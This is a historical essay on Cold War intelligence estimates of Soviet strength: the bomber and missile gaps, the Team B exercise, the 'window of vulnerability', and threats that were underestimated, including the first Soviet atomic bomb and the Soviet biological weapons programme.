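Meanwhile Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, had offered his services to the CIA and the British. In May 1961 he reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the ICBM force was practically non-existent. Other evidence suggested that the Soviets had decided to build only a few of their first ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, and wait for a better missile. The SS-6 was reliable but enormous, and its super-cooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long.

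In June 1961, the agencies partly corrected their estimate, putting the number of Soviet launchers at 50 to 100 for the middle of that year. The army and navy said "a few", and the air force said at least 120. The CIA (1961) explained in an annex that it had good production data on Soviet bombers, but that its missile figures depended much more on indirect evidence and on ideas about Soviet military thinking.

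By September the agencies had used satellites to identify three new complexes, all still under construction, and to rule out many suspected sites. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), dated 21 September, lowered their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The agencies believed they now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Only the air force dissented, with an estimate of about 50.

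The table compares the forecasts with the number of weapons the Soviets actually had. The missile counts in the last column come from Parkinson and Potter, who took them from the CIA's later analysis of the whole Soviet programme.

| Forecast made | For | Main figure | Air force | Army and navy | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, heavy bombers | about 1960-61 | 500 | 600-800 at one point | not given | about 200 at most |
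| November 1957, ICBMs | end of 1962 | 500 | agreed | not given | 38 in mid-1962, 91 in mid-1963 |
| February 1960, ICBM launchers | mid-1961 | 140-200 | 185 | about 140 | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350-450 | 640 | not given | 91 |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 150 (CIA) | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 (CIA) | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50-100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 4 |
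| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10-25 | about 50 | agreed | 4 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75-125 | about 250 | agreed | 91 |

Analysts forecast well once they could see the construction sites. The September range for mid-1963 included the true figure, which no earlier main forecast had done.

### Four missiles, or 10 to 25?

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND in these years and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, gives a different figure for 1961. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he writes that that year's National Intelligence Estimate found the Soviets had "exactly four ICBMs" at one site, Plesetsk, while the United States had about forty. Other works repeat these figures, including *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

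The declassified estimates do not support him. The agencies estimated 50 to 100 launchers in June and 10 to 25 in September. The September estimate says the number of launchers at Plesetsk "may be as few as two, but four or more is also possible". The agencies had not confirmed any launchers there. Censors have removed parts of the document, but not the ranges or this sentence about Plesetsk.

However, later in the 1960s, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviets had had four launchers in mid-1961. Ellsberg probably merged what the government believed in September 1961 with what it learned afterwards. The difference matters for judging the officials involved, because they knew then that the gap was imaginary but did not know that the Soviet force was quite so small.

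### What the fear bought

The cost of the two gaps is hard to estimate because the United States would have built many bombers and missiles without them. Some accounts attribute more than 2,000 B-47s and almost 750 B-52s to the bomber gap. But the gap cannot account for all the B-47s, because the B-47 entered service before the Soviets showed the Bison to anyone. The photographs of Soviet bases saved some money by giving the White House grounds to refuse extra B-52s.

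Spending after Sputnik is easier to connect with fear of Soviet missiles. Bird and Bird say that the government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once, and paid for new science programmes and aid to students. Eisenhower did not adopt the whole of the Gaither committee's plan. Even so, the United States deployed its first ICBMs in 1959 and was ahead by 1961 at the latest. By then it had committed itself to several overlapping missile systems to close a gap that was in fact in its own favour. The government could begin to sort out which of them it needed only after the September estimate, in the budgets of 1962 and 1963.

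### Were the forecasts reasonable?

Bird and Bird call the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", and there is a fair case for that view. The Soviets were the first to test an ICBM successfully, and they kept testing it, which usually means a country plans to deploy a weapon. All the agencies agreed that Soviet industry could build hundreds. Large parts of the country remained unphotographed, and a government that assumed the best about them would have been taking a serious risk. The same agencies were right about medium-range missiles. The September 1961 review confirmed their estimate of about 250 to 300 launchers, most of them within range of Europe. The Soviets also built a large ICBM force later in the 1960s, when the estimates were too low, according to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*.

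This defence works best for the main estimates of 1960 and 1961, which stated plainly how little direct evidence they had. It is much weaker for the November 1957 figure of 500 missiles. By April 1960 the agencies had examined 95 suspected places and found no operational base, yet in August the CIA's figure for mid-1961 was still 150, inside the range it had given in February. The army's footnote shows that someone with the same evidence could see the mistake at the time.

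The air force's position was circular as well as mistaken. One reason its intelligence chief gave for rejecting the September 1961 figure was that "The USSR's current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability." Yet the air force had long cited the Soviet missile force as proof of those aggressive aims. This argument fails Kaufmann's test for circular reasoning, forty years before the Iraq case. Keegan's claim about monasteries fails too, since on his reasoning a photograph with no missile in it showed only how well the Soviets had hidden one. Symington and Kennedy are harder to judge, because they repeated figures from officers who should have known the facts but also dismissed every denial from better-informed people.

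### What corrected them

Rivalry inside the government, combined with new observations, corrected the bomber estimates. The CIA wanted a larger part in military intelligence, which gave it a motive to check the air force's work, but it needed the bombers' tail numbers and then U-2 photographs to show that the work was wrong. The official forecasts were close to accurate by 1958, about three years after the air show.

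Rivalry between the agencies did less to correct the missile gap. It put a low estimate on the record and forced the air force to hand over its list of sites, but nobody could prove who was right without pictures, and the disagreement widened in August 1960. Colonel Penkovskiy's report helped, though it would not have persuaded the air force on its own. Photographs from the Corona satellites did the most to settle the dispute. By September 1961 the agencies were confident enough to write that they believed they would detect any major new programme of launch sites the Soviets began in the next year. None of them could have claimed this eighteen months earlier.

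Public debate did little to correct either claim, and for a time it made the missile gap claim worse. In January 1960 senators attacked the intelligence agencies for producing a more accurate forecast, and politicians benefited from using the older, less accurate one in the presidential campaign. Political pressure did push Eisenhower to resume the U-2 flights and Dulles to put more analysts on the problem, so the critics helped to produce the evidence against their own claim. That evidence came almost four years after the 1957 estimate and ten months after the election. Eisenhower had told Congress in January 1961, as he was leaving office, that the bomber gap "was always a fiction" and that the missile gap looked like another, according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare.

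The new estimate reached the public within days. On 25 September, four days after its date, Alsop reported its main finding, that the estimated maximum Soviet force had fallen from about 200 missiles to well under 50. On 21 October the Deputy Secretary of Defense, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States could answer a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in it. He meant Khrushchev to understand that Washington knew he had been bluffing. Some historians think the speech humiliated Khrushchev just after he had eased his demands over Berlin, and so made the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 more likely. The Soviet nuclear tests of that autumn were already under way when the agencies wrote their September estimate, so the speech did not cause them.

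Neither Eisenhower nor Gilpatric showed his audience photographs when he denied the missile gap. But Eisenhower had been defending his own record, while Gilpatric worked for a president who had campaigned on the gap and had nothing to gain by admitting that it did not exist.

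## Team B and the "window of vulnerability", 1976-1983

In the 1950s the CIA's economists corrected the bomber estimate partly because they were competing with air force intelligence. In 1976 the government deliberately set up a competition. It gave three panels of outsiders the secret data behind the yearly National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet nuclear forces and asked whether they would reach different conclusions. The outsiders became known as Team B, and the government's own analysts as Team A. If competition between arguments removes errors, this one should have improved the estimate. Historians can now check whether it did, because Soviet records of what the missiles could do have since become available.

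### Who picked the outsiders

The idea for Team B came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a part-time body of executives, retired officers and other public figures who reviewed the intelligence agencies' work. Its members believed that the agencies' estimates understated Soviet strength, and they had some grounds, since the forecasts of the 1960s had been too low. The CIA had also just raised its estimate of Soviet military spending from 6-8 per cent of national output to 11-13 per cent, as Pipes (1986) recounts in *Team B*, his defence of the exercise.

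William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, resisted the board's proposal in 1975 and had his own staff review the agency's record instead. According to the board's executive secretary, the review was so damning that Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, had to accept the outsiders. Bush agreed in June 1976.

One panel studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft and another studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, on Soviet strategic objectives, caused most of the controversy, and "Team B" usually refers to it. Its chairman was Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia who had criticised détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow.

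Accounts differ on who chose the members. Pipes says the CIA recruited him, that he took two names from its list, and that it approved seven of the nine others he proposed. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), found that members of the advisory board took an active part in selecting the panels.

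Nobody disputes that Pipes's panel leaned toward a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies held. Its report, which the CIA has released as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the panel's members came from analysts "known to take a more somber view" of that threat. They were asked to decide whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the agencies had estimated. No panel was asked to argue that those aims were less ambitious.

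### Reading Soviet minds

The panel mainly accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. Most American strategists thought that nuclear war would be mutual suicide, so nuclear weapons were useful only as a deterrent. The panel argued that the agencies had attributed this view to Soviet leaders without evidence. Analysts could learn a great deal about Soviet missiles from satellites and listening posts, but almost nothing about Soviet intentions, so they filled the gap with American assumptions.

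Pipes later illustrated the problem by saying that a knife cuts equally well for a chef and a street gang leader, but that buying one means something different in each case. To judge Soviet intentions, the panel looked at Soviet military writings, Russian history and the leadership's conduct. It concluded that Soviet leaders thought a nuclear war could be fought and won, and wanted the forces to win one. It warned of a threat that might peak between 1980 and 1983.

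The criticism of the agencies was sound. Even the Senate committee, which was unhappy with the exercise, thought the 1976 estimate discussed Soviet objectives too briefly to be useful. But the panel's own method had an obvious weakness, since officers in any country write about how to win because that is their job, and a general's article on victory does not show that his government expects to survive a nuclear war.

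### Five hundred Backfires

The panel applied its view of Soviet aims to ten subjects, including the Backfire, a new bomber. The agencies thought the bomber's main targets were in Europe, in China and at sea. The panel thought the Soviets might also use it against the United States, if tanker aircraft refuelled it on the way.

Team B's report set out quite fairly the evidence against the idea that the Soviets might use Backfire bombers to attack America. The Soviets had no large tanker fleet, their crews had practised refuelling very little, and the planes flew short missions from bases unsuited to attacking America. The panel's case for the idea relied heavily on numbers. It expected "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984". The Soviets were also building a smaller bomber, the Fencer, that suited European targets better, so 500 Backfires as well seemed too many for targets near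 Soviet borders.

At the time the Soviets had twenty-odd Backfires at two bases. To reach 500 they would have had to build nearly 70 a year for seven years. The panel cited photographs showing that the factory was expanding and suggested that output might go even higher. The air force had similarly used floor space to predict Bison numbers in 1956. The Soviets had 235 Backfires in 1984, according to a 2003 *Newsweek* article by Fareed Zakaria. That count leaves out any that had crashed, but crashes cannot account for a gap of more than 260.

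The forecast was badly wrong, but the word "perhaps" makes it an ordinary error. The panel made a worse error in inferring the bomber's purpose, because it used a doubtful production figure to discount the evidence it had about the crews' training and bases.

### The missing submarine detector

American missile submarines mattered more than any bomber because a submarine that nobody can find will survive a surprise attack and can retaliate. A Soviet system for finding submarines in the open ocean would have threatened the safest part of the American deterrent. Every year from 1971, the agencies judged that the Soviets would not develop such a system during the period the estimate covered.

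The panel disagreed. Soviet researchers had spent heavily on ways to detect submarines without listening for them, for instance by their magnetic effects or the disturbance they leave in the water. Given this spending, the panel wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It added that the Soviets might already have deployed some systems and would deploy more.

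It is a mistake to treat a failed search for a Soviet system as evidence that one exists. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a working system at 40 per cent, and thinks American intelligence would notice such a system half the time. If intelligence then notices nothing, the chance falls to 25 per cent. If intelligence could never notice one, the chance stays at 40 per cent. The chance cannot rise in either case. Heavy spending is a reason to start with a higher figure. A search that finds nothing is a reason to think that any system must be well hidden, but not that one exists. The army's intelligence chief had made the same point about Soviet missile bases in 1960. George Keegan, who once claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in monasteries, was among the experts who briefed Pipes's panel.

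The passage does badly on Kaufmann's tests for threat inflation, though worse on some than others. It applies a double standard, because the panel had criticised the agencies for making judgements without evidence, then suggested without evidence that the Soviets had deployed a system for finding American submarines. The reasoning is also close to circular, because the panel assumed that finding these submarines was among the highest Soviet priorities. On that premise, seeing a system and not seeing one would both confirm the threat.

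Kaufmann's test about unrelated worst-case claims is harder to apply. The panel found that the agencies had understated the danger on every subject it examined. Its members would have replied that the subjects were related because they were all part of one Soviet strategy. If so, the report repeatedly applied a single judgement about Soviet intentions.

In 1976 it was unclear whether disinterested experts would have found the claim plausible. The navy closely guarded much of the evidence, and the panel sensibly asked for a review by neutral scientists. It also wrote only that the Soviets "could" have such systems. An outside review came much later. In testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Evaluation of the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Triad* (1994), Eleanor Chelimsky of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that submerged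 American submarines were even harder to detect than people generally understood. Her staff knew of no current or long-term technology that would change this.

### The confrontation and the leaks

Team A and Team B met at CIA headquarters on 5 November 1976. The agency sent junior analysts to face generals, former officials and professors, and by Pipes's account one analyst was unable to speak when a Team B member questioned him. The Senate committee also criticised this mismatch. Pipes says that a month later Team A presented an estimate that agreed with his panel on all essential points.

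Howard Stoertz, who led Team A, disputed this in a letter to *Commentary*, the magazine that had published Pipes's defence. He wrote that the agencies had grown more worried each year because Soviet programmes kept expanding, and that they had adopted only some of the outsiders' points. The panel's own report partly supports him, since the panel acknowledged in it that the estimates had become more realistic in the previous two years. Pipes replied that a comparison of the drafts would prove him right.

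The exercise was supposed to be secret, but the *Boston Globe* described it in October, and on 26 December the *New York Times* reported on its front page that a new estimate found that the Soviets were seeking superiority. The Senate committee never established who had talked to the press. Senator Gary Hart thought the leaks served to justify new weapons by spreading a worst-case view of the Soviet threat.

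Editorial writers were mostly hostile, and Pipes complains that they questioned his panel's motives but never asked whether it was right. He has a point, but the panel had itself questioned motives when it suggested that the agencies played down Soviet submarine-hunting to protect an American missile programme. The government kept the report classified until 1992, so outsiders could hardly have tested it, and newspaper readers could judge little about the affair except motives.

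### The Committee on the Present Danger

The panel's views reached the public mainly through the Committee on the Present Danger, a bipartisan group of prominent people who thought the United States was falling behind. Its founders organised it in the summer of 1976 and announced it after that year's election. They included Paul Nitze, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense and a member of Pipes's panel. Pipes joined in 1977 and wrote two of its policy statements. The group held press conferences, commissioned polls and campaigned against SALT II, a proposed treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons.

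Team B's claims faced several organised opponents, although Friedman's theory suggests there would be none. President Carter wanted the treaty and a smaller defence budget, and many well-known scientists had built their influence on arms control. Yet Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote in February 1978 that the panel's view of Soviet aims had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy". Ronald Reagan, a member of the Committee, won the presidency in 1980 and gave nearly thirty of its members high posts within weeks.

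### How a first strike was supposed to work

The most influential form of the warning concerned American land-based missiles. The United States kept its nuclear weapons on bombers, submarines and about 1,000 missiles in underground silos. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union fitted missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. One Soviet missile with ten warheads could then attack five silos, aiming two warheads at each in case one missed. In the usual version of the argument, 210 of the Soviet Union's 1,400 missiles could destroy about 90 per cent of the American missiles in silos.

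The political part of the argument was that an American president would do nothing after such an attack. He would still have submarines and bombers, but in this scenario they could not destroy the remaining Soviet silos. He could attack Soviet cities, but the Soviets would then use their remaining missiles on American cities. Soviet leaders, knowing he would not respond, could press their demands around the world without firing a shot. This period of danger, the "window of vulnerability", would last from the early 1980s until new American missiles arrived later in the decade.

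The "window of vulnerability" depended on the accuracy of Soviet missiles, because a warhead has to land very close to a concrete silo to destroy it. Engineers measure accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half the warheads fall. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compared the American estimates with Soviet test data from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry.

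| Soviet missiles | American estimate | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| First multiple-warhead missiles, in service from 1974-75 | 470 m, then about 400 m after 1976 | 650-700 m |
| Improved versions, in service from 1979 | 220-280 m | 350-430 m |

Suppose a warhead destroys any silo within 300 metres of where it lands, and the Soviets fire two at each of 1,000 silos with no failures. If half the warheads land within 250 metres of their targets, about 136 silos survive. If half land within 400 metres, about 460 survive, and if half land within 700 metres, about 775 survive.

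Using the real yields and numbers of Soviet warheads, Podvig calculates that by 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the ability to destroy silos that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier. The Soviets did build missiles accurate to 220 metres, but they did not decide to develop them until 1983 and deployed them late in the decade.

The agencies also misjudged other parts of the balance. They thought Soviet silos could withstand at least 5,000 pounds per square inch, but the strongest could withstand only 1,500, and about 40 per cent could withstand 150 or less. In 1981-82 they expected the Soviets to have about 10,000 warheads on land-based missiles by 1988 if they ignored SALT II, but Soviet plans called for 6,200 to 6,500.

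Podvig relies heavily on one official's papers, but American intelligence later moved towards his conclusion. In 1985 it changed its accuracy estimate for one of the improved missiles from about 220 metres to about 390 metres.

### How the window closed

There were reasons to doubt the first-strike argument even without evidence from Soviet archives. According to an American estimate of December 1980, the American forces that survived a Soviet attack could destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet Union's economic value. Soviet leaders would have had to gamble that the president would not retaliate, and trust hundreds of missiles to work perfectly in an attack that nobody had ever rehearsed at full scale. Critics such as Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and intelligence analyst, made these points at the time, with little effect.

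The claim lost its force in 1983, when a commission appointed by Reagan and led by Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, reported that a disarming attack was virtually impossible, partly because of timing. Soviet submarines near the coast could hit bomber bases within minutes, but the missiles accurate enough to threaten silos needed about half an hour to arrive from Soviet territory. If the Soviets fired both at once, the president would have time to launch his land-based missiles after the bomber bases were hit and before the silos were. If they timed both to land together, the bombers would have enough warning to take off.

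The commission also recommended putting the MX, the new missile meant to close the window, into existing Minuteman silos, which were supposed to be indefensible. The administration had failed to find another basing plan that Congress would fund, so by 1983 the claim that the silos were vulnerable had become an obstacle to the missile it had helped to justify. As with the missile gap, an administration that had gained from the alarm was well placed to drop it.

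### Pipes and his critics

Pipes argues that critics should judge a claim by whether it is true, as they would a doctor's diagnosis, and that his panel broke a consensus that had silenced dissenting analysts. Stoertz replies that agencies had always been free to dissent. He agrees, however, that the later estimates were better than his own, and he gives Team B some of the credit for their closer attention to Soviet military doctrine. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends the panel's criticisms and says that American assessments continue to have some of the same faults.

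Pipes has a fair case on method, but the evidence is mostly against him on what the Soviets intended. Podvig finds that the Soviet programme put far more effort into surviving an attack than into carrying one out. The Soviets hardened silos and electronics, developed mobile missiles and dropped a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy. Senior Soviet officers interviewed after the Cold War denied seeking a first-strike force. Retired officers would probably deny it whether or not it was true, but the spending fits their account.

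In his answer to Stoertz, Pipes repeated the reasoning about the missing submarine detector. Stoertz had written that Soviet behaviour since 1977 cast doubt on the idea that Moscow expected to win a nuclear war. Pipes, who had treated Soviet boasts about victory as evidence for his view, conceded that they had become rarer but did not count this against it. He attributed the change largely to the publicity about Team B, which he said had taught Soviet leaders to keep quiet.

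Garthoff, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, later concluded that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms" proved wrong. In her history of the affair, subtitled *The Right Attacks the CIA*, Anne Cahn treats it as a political assault on détente. In *Team B*, Cahn and Prados (1993) call it a "trillion dollar experiment" and ask whether the panel contributed to the military build-up of the 1980s. It probably did, but its share can't be measured. Pipes claims influence on Reagan's policies but says the panel mostly expressed doubts that many officials already had.

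Gordon Mitchell, who studies political argument, is more worried about the precedent. He thinks Team B showed officials they could get around the intelligence agencies by giving raw data to a group whose views they already knew. He sees the same method in a 1998 commission on missile threats and in the Pentagon's work on Iraq before the 2003 war.

### When competing teams help

Moynihan offered the best defence of a one-sided panel. He argued that its purpose was to find out why the estimates had been wrong, so it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. He wrote that a similar exercise in 1962 would have needed sceptics about the missile gap.

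This works only if the organisers already know which way the estimate is wrong. In 1976 the advisory board was sure that the estimates understated Soviet capabilities, but it was wrong about missile accuracy. The official figure for the typical miss distance, 470 metres, already made the first multiple-warhead missiles look much more accurate than they were. After the outside panel on accuracy argued its case, the agencies generally moved to about 400 metres, which was further from the truth. The Senate committee praised the technical panels for their constructive give-and-take with the agencies. They may well have deserved the praise, but cooperation and expertise could not make up for the missing measurements.

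A panel that may argue in only one direction will improve an estimate that errs in the other direction, but it will make any other estimate worse. A fairer contest would have given a second group of outsiders, of equal standing, the same files and asked it to argue the opposite case. It would also have asked for forecasts that people could check later, as they could check the Backfire figure in 1984.

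Even a balanced debate can fail to correct an inflated claim when evidence is missing. The armed services disagreed about the missile gap, but in 1960 even their lowest forecast of Soviet missiles was far too high, because nobody had yet photographed enough of the Soviet Union.

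## Cold War dangers that were underestimated

Writers on threat inflation cite the bomber gap, the missile gap and the window of vulnerability because all three were false alarms. Cases chosen for that reason can't show how often alarms are false, but a reader who knows only these cases will expect the next alarm to be false too.

People also tend to remember the errors they fought over. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes many mistakes in US agencies' forecasts from the 1950s that caused no dispute among the agencies and never became a public issue. The agencies expected too many Soviet submarines and aircraft carriers and too few medium bombers. They also put the Soviet armed forces at 4 to 4.5 million men when the real number had reached nearly 6 million.

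### Stalin's bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. British intelligence had forecast January 1951.

In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, Steury (2005) traces the American forecast to a single paragraph from October 1946, in which analysts with very little evidence wrote that the Soviets might have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. The analysts revisited the question regularly over the next three years and moved towards the later date, which made their forecast more precise but less accurate.

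Soviet secrecy explains part of the mistake. The Ministry for Internal Affairs ran the weapons sites, which were deep inside the country, and Soviet scientists had stopped discussing atomic research openly when the war began. Some of the information that did get out suggested slow progress. The CIA's July 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, reports that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947.

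Without direct evidence about the Soviet bomb program, the analysts based their estimates on uranium supplies. Pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and the United States and Britain had taken control of the main sources elsewhere. The analysts also based their timetable on the American project, although the Soviets had spies inside that project, German scientists working for them and the great advantage of knowing that a bomb could work.

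By 1947 the CIA had evidence that the Soviets were not short of uranium ore, as had been assumed. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Producers could use calcium that pure to separate uranium metal from ore, and nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much of it. The shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and analysts inferred that the Soviets were building two plutonium reactors. But the analysts also believed that the Soviets had too little ore for such a programme, so they concluded that it was going badly. The Soviets had in fact been mining usable deposits in the Urals since at least 1946.

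The same analysts also considered a worst case, in which the Soviets matched the American pace from June 1947 onwards. The report concluded that even then the Soviets could not have a bomb before January 1950. They had one four months before that date. Worst-case estimates usually exaggerate a danger, but this one understated it because the analysts had kept their mistaken belief about uranium.

A last missed clue appears in a July 1949 status report, since published by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. The CIA had signs that the Soviets had finished a plant for extracting plutonium, but the report suggested that they might have built it before they had any plutonium to extract, as the Americans had done during the war.

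No one in the CIA seems to have gained from predicting a late date for the first Soviet bomb. The forecast's failure was a leading reason that the office responsible for it was abolished in 1950. Other officials had a reason to raise the alarm. Burr notes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a system for detecting tests to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". Strauss could make that case without knowing when the Soviets would be ready. An interim network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949, and the White House was able to announce the Soviet test on 23 September.

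Public debate could hardly have improved the forecast, because the critics had never heard of the Bitterfeld calcium. The case is also awkward for Kaufmann's definition of threat inflation. A warning in July 1948 that the Soviets would have a bomb by the following summer would have been right, but it would have counted as inflation under the first of his tests because it went beyond what the government's experts thought plausible.

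### The missile build-up of the 1960s

Once they had satellites, the agencies could count Soviet launchers quite well. They were much worse at forecasting how many the Soviets would build. Garthoff's ICBM figures come from the National Intelligence Estimates themselves:

| Estimate made | For | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | mid-1969 | 400-700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | mid-1970 | 400-700 | 1,371 |
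| October 1965 | mid-1970 | 500-800 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1975 | 500-1,000 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | mid-1976 | 800-1,200 | 1,601 |

The agencies assumed that Soviet leaders would stop building missiles once they had enough to deter an attack. Even the air force, which had the most to gain from a high forecast, predicted in its 1964 dissent that the Soviets would have only 600 to 900 missiles in mid-1970.

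American analysts also underestimated the Soviet missile force aimed at Europe and Asia. In September 1961 they expected the Soviets to stop at 350 to 450 medium- and intermediate-range launchers, but the total reached 709. Garthoff blames mirror-imaging, the fault that Team B later found in the intelligence agencies. The analysts worried most about weapons that could reach the United States and assumed that Soviet planners had the same priorities, although the Soviets faced NATO nuclear forces close to their borders.

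Albert Wohlstetter, the RAND strategist who had warned about surprise attack in 1959, made these underestimates a public issue. *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) tested the claim, often made by supporters of arms control, that the United States invariably overestimated Soviet forces and then built too many weapons in response. It compared 51 newly declassified predictions about Soviet missiles and bombers with what the Soviets had deployed by mid-1972. The predictions came from the annual Posture Statements, in which the Secretary of Defense presents his programmes to Congress.

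Most of the predictions had a low and a high figure. The low figure never exceeded the real number, the midpoint exceeded it twice in 51 cases, and the high figure exceeded it nine times. The midpoint averaged 67 per cent of the real number for ICBMs, 74 per cent for submarine missiles, 77 per cent for medium bombers and 91 per cent for heavy bombers.

Those percentages overstate the forecasters' accuracy, because many of the missiles already existed or were under construction when they made the forecast. Suppose that 800 launchers exist or are under construction, an official predicts 1,000, and the total turns out to be 1,400. The prediction is 71 per cent of the total, but the official foresaw only 200 of the 600 new launchers. Wohlstetter made a similar adjustment and found that the midpoints accounted for a third of the growth in ICBMs and just under half of the growth in submarine missiles.

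### Did Wohlstetter choose his data fairly?

Wohlstetter preferred the Posture Statements to the intelligence estimates because their forecasts were precise and the Secretary had said that his high figures were above the highest in the national estimates. The Secretary also used these forecasts to justify weapons programmes, so they bore directly on the claim that exaggerated forecasts drove the arms race. Wohlstetter left out short-term forecasts, which mostly concerned the completion of launchers the Soviets had already started and had been accurate to within about 3 per cent on average. In his second article, he argued that predictions about weapons not yet visibly begun mattered most for American decisions.

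The best-known reply, by the former defence official Paul C. Warnke, did not contest any of this. Writing in 1975, he compared the two countries to apes on a treadmill and argued that competing for nuclear advantage was senseless, whoever was ahead. His grandson recounts in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019) that other contributors to the magazine disagreed about how to measure nuclear superiority. He also mistakenly describes Wohlstetter's data as coming from intelligence reports. This matters because a Secretary of Defense defending a budget has different reasons for choosing a number than an intelligence analyst does.

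Still, there are fair objections to the choice of data. The 51 predictions are not independent, because the same officials repeated much the same assumption every year about several weapons. The series also begins in 1962, just after the agencies had corrected their estimates of the missile gap, so it leaves out the worst overestimates. And it counts only offensive weapons; the record would have looked more mixed if it had included defences. In the late 1960s the agencies forecast widespread Soviet missile defences, with up to 7,000 launchers, but the Soviets deployed them only around Moscow.

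The claim that the United States invariably overestimated the Soviet threat is still false. Garthoff's figures, from a different set of documents, also show that it underestimated Soviet ICBMs. Wohlstetter drew the moderate conclusion that officials sometimes overestimate, sometimes underestimate "and sometimes even get it right". That is easier to defend than the claims others based on his work. Two years later, for example, Team B drew on his argument to claim that the agencies were still understating the threat.

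Public debate could have caught this error, since much of the evidence was public. In January 1968 the Pentagon announced that the Soviets had gone from 340 operational launchers to 720 in a year, and said it expected the growth to slow. A newspaper could have compared such predictions with the next year's count. According to Wohlstetter, commentators instead dismissed reports of Soviet growth as the Pentagon's annual scare tactics. Because the missile gap had been exaggerated, they continued to expect exaggeration even as the number of Soviet missiles rose.

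The air force would have gained from greater alarm, but other officials could use a large threat to argue for doing less. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, argued against a large missile defence, saying the Soviets could build enough missiles to overwhelm it.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The West missed a far more secret danger, the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and possessing such weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet government then expanded its programme. It did much of the work through Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that it presented as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise.

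Ken Alibek, a former first deputy director of Biopreparat, said that more than 60,000 people worked in the whole Soviet biological weapons programme at its peak in the late 1980s. That figure comes from one insider, but the programme was the largest of its kind in history. Its scientists worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

Western governments had one strong clue in April 1979, when an outbreak of anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. American officials suspected a leak and raised the matter publicly in 1980. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that explanation plausible. These outside experts helped keep a correct suspicion in doubt, the opposite of what the marketplace of ideas is supposed to do. But they had no access to the laboratory, and the accusation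 came from a government with an obvious interest in making it.

The programme stayed largely hidden for 17 years after the convention. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and revealed that the civilian enterprise was a cover. He also described research on antibiotic-resistant plague. The British and American governments raised this privately with Mikhail Gorbachev because they did not want to endanger his reforms. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Alibek left for the United States that year and gave a fuller account of the programme.

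Alibek said that he and his colleagues had believed that the Americans were still secretly making biological weapons and that Nixon's announcement was a trick. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation. The belief had some basis, because the United States had run a large programme until 1969 and the convention gave Moscow no way to check that it had ended. But the Soviets had no good evidence that it had continued, and their inflated view of the American threat helped to sustain their own biological weapons programme.

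There were other causes too. The Soviet programme was decades old by then, and some Soviet biologists had something to gain. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, promoted genetic research to the leadership partly for its military uses, and his field received money and laboratories. No Soviet newspaper or opposition party could ask whether the Americans were really cheating.

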